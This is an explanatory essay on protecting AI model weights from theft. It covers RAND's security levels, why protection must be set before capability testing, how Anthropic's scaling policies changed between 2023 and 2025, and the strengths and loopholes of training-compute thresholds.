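# Triggers for AI weight security: raw compute, effective compute, distance from the frontier, and measured capability

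## Model weights, security levels and what a trigger is

A large AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. A company that keeps its weights private usually sells access to the model through an online service, where it can monitor what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. Anyone who copies the weights has the model itself, without those controls. Weight security is the set of measures that stop unauthorised people from copying or altering the weights. These measures cost money and slow research, so developers try to match them to the danger a model poses, but they have to commit to much of the work before the model exists. A trigger is a rule for making that commitment in advance. It says which protection the developer must provide once a particular measurement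 passes a set value.

### What a thief gains

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, set out the case for guarding weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A model's weights contain the results of all its expensive inputs, which are computing, data and accumulated improvements in method. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that cost but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or less than seven dollars for a million words. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning how a computer combines the numbers in the weights, and might infer it from their structure. These prices are old and the models have since been surpassed, but the gap between training and running costs is so large that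 the figures could change a lot without closing it.

The thief also escapes the owner's restrictions. The filters and monitoring that the company runs around the model don't come with the weights, and whoever holds the weights can train away the safeguards built into them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that further training can weaken a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, adds that misuse is harder to monitor when weights run on someone's own machines than when people use the model through a company's interface.

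Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice the theft, and there is nothing to return. A company can change a stolen password or repair a flawed online service, but it cannot delete a file from someone else's computer, and that person can share further copies. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Once stolen weights spread, the situation would roughly resemble that of open-weight models, which anyone may download. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by George Balston for the British defence institute RUSI, describes the capabilities of open-weight models as beyond any developer's control.

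Weight theft is different from two other ways a company can lose a model's value. The first is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the company's model and so copies some of its abilities. Senior US officials called the practice stealing in July 2026, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of attacks, but securing the weights better would not prevent it, because the rival gets the outputs through the ordinary service. The second is a rival learning the techniques behind the model, which RAND covered in a follow-up report on algorithmic insights. These insights are far harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while weights are a single large object that a company can lock up in a few places.

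### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND found that several companies had promised security in proportion to risk, but that their policies contained no concrete plans for security measures. It proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of getting at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. Each level also includes the measures required at the levels below it.

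| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Typical members of that class | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Access logs, multifactor authentication, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights only on servers, logging of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
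| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to run more than 100 such operations a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
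| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 gives defenders time to notice a theft. Frontier models, those that match or exceed the most advanced of their time, fill terabytes of storage. If a hardware device lets only one megabyte a second out of the building, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them highly useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

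Confidence is lower at the higher security levels. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A policy that promises "SL4" therefore specifies the attacker fairly clearly but the required measures much less clearly.

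RAND's later report, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes a standardised framework of 262 security controls for SL3, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and are again meant to protect against organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed the framework so that an organisation could put it in place step by step within six to 12 months. This is a design goal, not a forecast for any particular company, but it gives anyone who sets a trigger a rough idea of how much notice a developer needs to reach SL3.

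SL5 also looks more achievable than it did in 2024, when RAND called it currently impossible and expected some of the work needed for higher security levels to take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for data centres at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a developer could build SL5 facilities today from proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These facilities would run models that have finished training, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A research cluster where engineers change the code every day could hardly operate under those conditions.

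None of this work settles which model needs which security level. RAND wrote in 2024 that its levels only relate security measures to likely outcomes and do not imply which outcomes should be required. That requirement has to come from a company's policy or a law, as when Anthropic ties capability thresholds to SL4.

### From plan to release

A rule that requires protection "in time" makes sense only in relation to the schedule of a training run. The run begins with planning, when the developer chooses the model size, the data and the computing budget, and no weights worth stealing exist yet. Developers measure the computing budget in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

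During pre-training, a model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other material, and the training process adjusts its weights after each batch of errors. Engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that a hardware failure does not destroy all their progress. A late checkpoint can be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes searching for additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a run that saves dozens of checkpoints creates many such copies.

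The next stage of training is reinforcement learning. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the developer sets thousands of copies of the model to work on tasks in parallel, sees which attempts succeed, and updates the weights to make the successful behaviour more common. This cycle repeats for weeks, sometimes months, so a model can be considerably more capable after this stage than it was after pre-training.

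Evaluation usually comes next, although developers can also test checkpoints earlier. Testers try to find out what the model can do, and the result depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. The developer then uses the model internally. *Scaling Securely*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before the public sees them. The last stage is release, most often through an online service, sometimes by installing the model on a customer's own computers, and for open-weight models by publishing the weights.

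RAND treats training, research on trained models, internal deployment, public service and installation at a customer's site as five separate environments that each need protection. The number of people and machines near the weights tends to grow from one stage to the next. But the most serious theft could happen well before release, from a checkpoint that nobody outside the company knows about.

### The parts of a trigger

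Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe thresholds as predefined values above which people deem additional safety measures necessary. They add that thresholds differ in the metric they use and in the function they serve. For weight security it helps to divide the idea a little more finely. Suppose a company adopts the following rule: if the plan for a training run calls for more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the company must reach SL3 before it saves the first checkpoint. The rule has four parts:

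- what the company measures (training compute);
- the value that counts (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP);
- when someone takes the reading (at the planning stage);
- what protection follows, and by when (SL3, before the first checkpoint).

Changing any part changes the rule. If the company takes the reading from its computing logs at the end of the run, the number is more accurate, but by then the checkpoints have spent months under weaker protection. If the last part requires only "appropriate" security, the trigger can fire without obliging anyone to do anything specific. Public debate tends to focus on the second part, the number, although the third and fourth parts do as much to determine how well the weights are protected from theft.

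In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives two reasons for fixing such values early. Severe hazards can take significant resources and lead time to address, and decisions about safety measures become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. The second reason is especially strong in a company with a launch date, where the people who judge whether a model needs costly protection also want to ship it. Written frameworks of this kind are now common among the largest developers. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number at the start of that year.

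Four kinds of trigger are in use or under discussion. A raw-compute trigger fires when the total FLOP spent on training passes a fixed number, regardless of how good the training method is. An effective-compute trigger first converts that total into the FLOP that an older, fixed training method would have needed to reach the same performance. A frontier-relative trigger depends on how far a model is from the strongest existing models, so the threshold moves whenever they improve. A capability trigger depends on what tests show or forecasts predict a model can do, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon.

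Another option is to set a limit on risk itself instead of these stand-ins. In aviation, US guidance says that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider such a limit ideal in theory, but they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then act mainly on the capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum largely agrees, and notes that aviation has empirical data and well-understood ways of failing, which frontier AI lacks.

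### Three tests for a trigger

A trigger is measurable if someone can reliably determine its value at the time the rule specifies. A developer and an outsider, such as a regulator, can get very different answers. A developer can forecast its own training compute from its training plan and check the forecast against its logs, while an outsider without access to either has to estimate. Koessler and colleagues say compute is easy to measure and forecast early in development. Capabilities are harder to measure than compute but easier than risk, and the result depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit them.

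A trigger is gameable if a developer can keep the measurement below the threshold without making theft of the model any less dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates, and the same incentive exists wherever a company evaluates its own models. Even without bad faith, a team that stops elicitation a week early because of a deadline will report less capability than a patient thief could elicit.

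The hardest test for a trigger is whether it is predictive, meaning that the models that set it off are the ones that need protection. That need can't be measured directly; it is a judgement about what a model could do in the wrong hands and who would make the effort to steal it. A trigger can err in both directions. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a compute threshold may miss smaller models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. For weight security, a miss is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm leaves a company with expensive controls and slower research, but it can relax the controls once tests find no dangerous capabilities. If a miss leads to theft, tightening security afterwards won't recover the stolen copy.

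## Why protection has to be chosen before a model can be tested

A developer has to choose how well to protect a model before testing it for dangerous abilities, even though the test results would be the most direct basis for that choice. By the time the results arrive, the weights have been on the developer's machines for months, and a thief may already have a copy. The developer therefore has to base the choice on something it can know earlier.

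### The weights exist before the test results

Anyone who copies an early checkpoint can carry on with the training, while reliable tests of what the model can do come much later.

Better scheduling would not remove this delay. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, explained why in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to match safeguards to what its models can do. Testing a model partway through training takes effort, and a serious test will probably require fine-tuning, or further training on more specific material. A partly trained model hasn't gone through the later stages that bring out its abilities, and its performance may not rise in step with the compute used. A low score midway through training could mean that the model will never be able to do the task, or only that it can't do it yet.

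Testing a model seriously takes a lot of work. In the full assessment described in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), staff work out who might misuse the model and how, then test it on the relevant tasks. They try to get as much from the model as a realistic attacker could, using versions without the safety training that makes it refuse. They also forecast how much the results could rise with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. Anthropic wrote that the testing and the resulting decision should ideally take about a month from the point when a model becomes notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed.

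A month is long enough to steal a model. Even at the data limit in RAND's SL4 example, a thief could copy out a whole model in 23 days if nobody noticed.

The thief can also add capabilities later that the half-trained model lacked. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model included any model that could do certain dangerous things either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% of the total training cost, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or connecting the model to tools. In 2024 the company said its assessments left a margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing and improved it until it crossed a threshold. It admitted that such improvements were very hard to estimate given the state of research.

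Tests can also be wrong. Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic discovered that a model already in use was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Neither step would affect a copy that had already been stolen.

### How long protection takes to build

Suppose that someone reads the trigger on date *r*, the security controls take a time *L* to build, and the first checkpoint worth stealing appears on date *c*. The protection is in time only if

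*r* + *L* ≤ *c*.

For SL3, RAND's design goal puts *L* at six to 12 months.

In a hypothetical run that starts on 1 January, pre-training takes three months, reinforcement learning two months and testing one month, and the checkpoints are worth stealing from 1 March. A developer that waits for the test results on 1 July before starting on SL3 would finish between January and July of the next year, after its checkpoints had spent 10 to 16 months under weaker protection. To be ready by 1 March, it would have had to start between March and September of the year before the run, perhaps before it had decided how large the model would be.

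A late trigger leaves the weights exposed for months, whatever dates are chosen. If the developer starts building the protection only when the tests end, the weights are exposed for at least the testing time plus the building time. With a month of tests and the fastest SL3 schedule, that is seven months even for a very short training run, and a longer run adds to it.

The length of the run matters more for a trigger checked on the first day of training. It is early enough only if no checkpoint is worth stealing for the first six to 12 months. A developer that plans to finish its run in five months cannot meet the condition for SL3 unless it has already started building the protection.

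Part of the lead time goes into hiring. In 2024, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard, which is aimed mainly at non-state attackers, to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At a company of 2,000 people, that means 100 to 200 staff. A developer that learns from a test result that it needs these staff still has to recruit them or move them from other work.

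A developer could use tests of its current model to decide how to protect the next one. If the current model comes close to a threshold, the developer starts building stronger protection and has until the successor's first valuable checkpoint to finish. This works if the interval between models is longer than the lead time and the successor isn't a bigger jump than the developer expected. Even without a new model, the existing one may need stronger protection before it can be built. Anthropic required a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, because those could make an existing model notably more capable. Six months is also the fastest schedule for SL3, so a model that passes its tests in spring might need stronger protection by autumn, the earliest that a project begun in spring could finish.

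The timetable for SL5 is longer still. Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first draft of their SL5 standard to requirements that developers must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and obtaining hardware, because developers can't retrofit them quickly. Some of the protection has to be built into the AI chips. Chipmakers need years to develop those features, and customers can't influence them after the design stage.

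The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft, wants leading developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Each developer therefore has to decide when to start preparing and, possibly years later, when to activate. Under the draft, each developer designates the capability thresholds at which a model needs SL5. Test results can inform the decision to activate if they arrive at least six months before SL5 is needed, but a developer has to start preparing based on a forecast.

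A model's release is a poor time for either decision. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as developers approach fully automated AI research, they will get more of a model's economic value from using it for research inside the company and less from serving customers. A developer might then keep its most valuable model in-house, and a trigger tied to release would never apply.

### Anthropic's 2023 rules

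Anthropic's first policy distinguished the risks of using a model from what it called containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. A model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, for example, would be dangerous if stolen, even if the company had never released it. Anthropic therefore committed to having its ASL-3 containment measures in place before training a model that needed them. These measures were meant to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states.

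Anthropic applied the standard to any model that was dangerous at any stage of its training, including after pre-training but before it was trained to refuse harmful requests. Without this rule, a company could store all of a dangerous model's checkpoints under ordinary security because the finished version refused harmful requests and seemed safe. A thief could then take an earlier checkpoint, or remove the refusals from the finished model for less than 1% of the training cost.

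Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic explained that first training an ASL-3 model meant continuing a run past the point at which the ASL-3 warning tests fired, so "before training an ASL-3 model" could mean partway through a run. Anthropic would test at set intervals, using tests designed to fire before the model reached ASL-3 (the 4x interval and 6x safety buffer are covered under effective compute). If a test fired and the containment measures were ready, the company would activate them and continue. If they weren't ready, it would pause and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to ASL-3, the company would not resume training until the measures were in place.

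In effect, the run had to wait until the security work was done. On RAND's timetable, a company that had done no work on SL3 might have to stop for six to 12 months. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Because such a delay would be expensive, a company has good reason to build security early, but its staff also have a reason to conclude that the warning test was too cautious.

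Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would also forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. These forecasts would inform executives and the board, and would come early enough to build new security. But Anthropic stated that they were not hard commitments, so they didn't oblige anyone to build it.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that a model had gone beyond the next safety level during training without anyone noticing. On discovering this, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting them. The company would then investigate the failure and change its policy, for example by testing more often. Locking down the weights can stop the next theft, but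 it has no effect on a copy that has already been stolen. Deleting the weights after a theft would destroy the company's own investment and leave the thief with the only copy.

### How the wording changed in 2024 and 2025

The later versions shifted the emphasis from training to storage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May of that year, kept most of the 2024 wording on this point.

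| Activity | September 2023 | October 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause after a confirmed warning until the containment measures are ready | Continue training more capable models with regular assessments; pause if a model in pre-training matches one that needs ASL-3 security and that security isn't ready | Same rule as 2024 |
| Storing weights | ASL-3 containment measures for any model dangerous at any stage of training | Allowed if the model is far enough below the threshold or has the required safeguards; otherwise interim measures or, as a last resort, deletion | Same rule as 2024 |
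| Deploying | Extra measures, including intensive testing by experts who try to cause misuse | Same two conditions as for storage, with interim measures or withdrawal if the safeguards aren't ready | Same rule as 2024 |

Both later versions still described the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the section on what Anthropic could do permitted it to "deploy or store" a model under certain conditions. A storage rule takes effect once there is a model to assess. If the assessment found that the model needed ASL-3 protection and Anthropic couldn't provide it immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, for instance by moving the weights to an isolated network that met the standard and had no other purpose. Anthropic expected that, with such measures, it would rarely have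 to delete the model.

Under the pause rule, once Anthropic had determined that a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't yet in place, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability. As worded, the rule didn't stop the first model to cross a threshold, which could do so in the middle of training and stay under the older security standard until an assessment detected the crossing. The 2023 rules were meant to stop that first model before it reached the capability level of concern.

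The later policies included some advance warning. Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or come close to it, by the time a model could independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This milestone came before the capability of concern, automating AI research, so the security team had time to prepare. When a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, could also limit further training until the ASL-3 measures were ready. Because the milestone was an aim and the limit was optional, neither bound the company as firmly as the 2023 pause.

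In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each capability threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Describing safeguards early helps with planning, but a company can describe controls long before it has built them.

The same version narrowed the list of people the ASL-3 controls had to stop. In 2024, Anthropic had excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state but promised controls against most other insider risk. In 2025, it also excluded anyone who had persistent access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. These people are the most likely to handle checkpoints during a training run. Meeting the 2025 standard early would therefore have given less protection against theft by staff than meeting the 2024 standard on the same day.

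### What a partly trained model is worth

The timing argument depends on someone wanting to steal the checkpoints. A checkpoint from the first week of a run is probably not worth much. Anthropic's 1% rule implicitly reflects this, since a checkpoint doesn't count as an ASL-3 model if a thief would have to do most of the training to make it dangerous.

A thief saves more by stealing a later checkpoint. If GPT-4's reported cost of $78 million were spread evenly over the run and the thief could train as efficiently as OpenAI, finishing the training would cost about $39 million from the halfway point, about $8 million from 90%, and less than $1 million from 99%. These sums don't measure how capable each checkpoint is, and capability may not rise evenly. Anthropic's 1% figure doesn't measure it either, because it is a threshold the company chose for its policy.

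The main conclusion holds even if this objection is right and only the finished model is worth stealing. A developer that starts on SL3 after the tests still leaves that model exposed for seven months or more. The developer must therefore check the trigger before the tests in either case, and the value of early checkpoints affects only how far in advance.

A thief who wants to finish the training also needs computing power and know-how. The cost of computing rules out many amateurs and some criminal groups, at least for checkpoints stolen midway through a run. It is a much smaller obstacle for states and rival companies, the attackers most likely to have large computing clusters already.

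Keeping the training method secret protects a model less than it might seem. RAND noted in 2024 that a model's architecture contains much less information than its weights, that many more people need to know it, and that an engineer could memorize it. Developers often collect training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they don't have exclusive control over it. A thief can also finish the model with a different method, perhaps at a higher cost or with a worse result.

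In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to limit knowledge of training techniques and settings to the staff who needed it, but fully separating access to the code was still a goal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting such know-how from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work and travel, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. A developer that relied on secret methods to make stolen checkpoints useless would therefore have to start just as early.

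### The cost to research

Strong protection can slow the work it protects, which is a better objection than the claim that checkpoints are worthless. RAND found that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some of its experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggested that tightly restricted software for working with the weights could ease the conflict between security and productivity, because researchers could then run experiments without being able to copy the model.

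The SL5 draft would impose tighter limits during training itself. Thiergart and colleagues would require all systems with direct access to protected weights to be in enclosures that each occupy a single building. Code could run there only after passing tests and being cryptographically signed. Transfers above a set data rate would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several sites requires exchanging updates between them, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could make this infeasible. They mention carrying the updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative. They list the security of long-distance links as an open question and say that new evidence may change the requirement.

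A company that accepts such limits alone could also fall behind its competitors. Nevo makes this point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes that the United States develop the tools and facilities first, without necessarily using all of them immediately. He argues that having them available would not in itself slow AI progress and would let developers raise their security quickly if a model became important to national security. This weakens the objection to preparing early, because research time would be lost only after the protections were activated. Someone would still have to pay for the preparation, and Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

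His proposal includes small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not pre-train new ones. Among other uses, they would provide emergency housing for models found after training to need strong protection. RAND's design for secure data centres has a similar scope. Such facilities would shorten the wait after a worrying test result, because the building would already exist. But they would not protect checkpoints saved during the training run, so a thief who had copied one would still have it after the model was moved.

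Even a developer that has prepared its controls must decide when to activate the ones that slow research. RAND raised the possibility of applying security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a similar default later in the process. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Moving that default to the start of training would protect the checkpoints, but it would also slow research on models that turn out to be harmless. To limit that delay, a developer needs a way to identify risky runs at the planning stage, when the computing budget is one of the few things it knows.

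## Raw training compute as a trigger

A developer can calculate the compute for a training run from decisions it makes when planning it. This is easy for pre-training, but the total also depends on how much of the surrounding work the developer includes. For a model near a threshold, that choice can determine whether the weights get stronger protection.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The first uses the design of the model. For many large language models,

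*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for those *P* is the number of active parameters, the ones that a given token uses.

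Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

This is 4% below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. If the developer then uses 10% more compute for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.056 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which exceeds the threshold provided that the rule counts reinforcement learning.

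The second method uses the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time they run in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak number of operations per second and *U* is the average fraction of that peak it achieves. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need about 75 days to perform the 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP above. If utilisation was actually 53%, the same chips would have performed more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time.

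The European Commission accepts estimates from either method if the developer believes they are accurate to within 30%, partly because developers may have to make them before training ends. If the estimate is 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer that wanted to protect every run above 10<sup>26</sup> would have to act on any estimate above about 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

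A developer can also stay under the threshold without any accounting trick, by training on slightly less data. In the example, training on 37.8 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion would keep the total, including reinforcement learning, just under 10<sup>26</sup>. The model would be almost as capable, and almost as dangerous if someone stole it.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

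Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and everything done to the model afterwards. By contrast, the European Commission says developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions.

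In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. One reason was that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models that they knew of. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again each time someone fine-tuned a model. The first reason is out of date. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, developers found around September 2024 how to make good use of far more compute after pre-training, mainly to teach models to reason. Epoch cites one estimate that this compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, so Epoch expected the growth to slow.

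If a rule leaves out reinforcement learning, a developer can stop pre-training below the threshold and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning. Even if the rule includes it, the developer may not know in advance whether it will cross the threshold, because it knows the size of its pre-training run at the start but may extend reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving. In the example, the developer needs only 4% more compute to cross the threshold, and by then it has been saving valuable checkpoints for months. A planning-stage trigger therefore has to count the largest amount of reinforcement learning the developer might do.

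Synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, raises a similar question. Suppose a larger model with a trillion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the whole batch takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, of which the kept tokens account for 10<sup>24</sup>. Adding the compute for the whole batch to the pre-training in the example brings the total above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but adding only the compute for the kept tokens doesn't. The European Commission requires developers to count the discarded text as well, unless the data is publicly accessible. The exception exists because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but it would also let a developer exclude this compute from its total by publishing the text.

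The larger model also took compute to train. If a developer distils a smaller "student" from a larger "teacher", the European Commission does not require the student's total to include the teacher's training. For the example, the difference is enormous if the teacher also trained on 40 trillion tokens:

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 0.96 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
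| The above and reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| The above and all the synthetic text | 1.16 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| The above and the teacher's own training | 3.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They recommended that regulators account for this reduction when calculating a reused model's total compute. The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a student model could fall below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP while being nearly as capable as its teacher model, although the EU can also classify models on other grounds, such as benchmarks.

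How well the student's weights are protected can depend on who trained the teacher. If the same developer trained both, the teacher triggers the security requirement, and the developer can use the same security for the student. This would be voluntary, since the student's own training compute doesn't require it. If a rival trained the teacher, the student's developer may never have trained a model above the threshold and so may have no strong security.

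### Reused models and abandoned runs

Without a rule on merging, a developer could train two models with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each, average their weights and report that neither crossed 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Commission addresses this by adding up the training compute of all the weights that go into a merged model. It also does this when a developer starts a new model from existing weights.

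Model expansion is harder to deal with. The developer trains a small model, enlarges its network and continues training, which takes less compute than training the large model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at 20–76%. A model that would have needed 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP from scratch might then need between 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Even if the developer honestly counts the compute from both stages, the total is below 10<sup>26</sup>, so Pistillo and Villalobos suggest also correcting for the saving. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, so a regulator would find it difficult to defend a precise correction.

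A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not know how much compute the original took. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have treated the fine-tuned version as a new model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this on evidence that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute raised general performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount.

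Under a 15% rule, the reinforcement learning in the example wouldn't count if the regulator classed it as fine-tuning, and the model would stay below 10<sup>26</sup>. A company could also avoid the rule by fine-tuning a model in several rounds of 14% each, unless the rule adds the rounds together. The evidence for the 15% figure is about general performance, but a thief may care about a single ability, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that fine-tuning can significantly affect narrow tasks.

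Failed and exploratory runs account for much of a developer's computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The European Commission's training compute total leaves out failed experiments with synthetic data and exploratory research that helps the final model only through what people learn from it. It also leaves out compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore shift some of the work into training a better reward model, and that compute would not count toward the total.

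These exclusions make sense for estimating what the final model can do, but they work less well for deciding which files need protection. Suppose a company abandons a run at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP because the model is disappointing at coding. The run adds nothing to its successor's total, but its checkpoints may remain on the company's servers and could be useful to a thief who wants the model for something else. A weight-security rule should therefore apply to each set of saved weights and count the compute that went into it, whether or not the developer finishes the model.

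### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the best metric for an initial assessment of a model. Developers plan large runs carefully because the hardware is expensive, so they have a compute estimate before training begins. Calculating compute also takes very little work compared with a month of capability tests. Heim and Koessler give weight protection as an example of how an early estimate helps, since a developer can put strong cybersecurity in place before starting its largest runs.

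Larger training runs also cost more. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that computing for a 10<sup>26</sup> run cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup>, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. A high security trigger would likewise cover organisations that can more easily pay for guards, isolated networks and security staff. As computing gets cheaper, though, poorer organisations will cross the same threshold.

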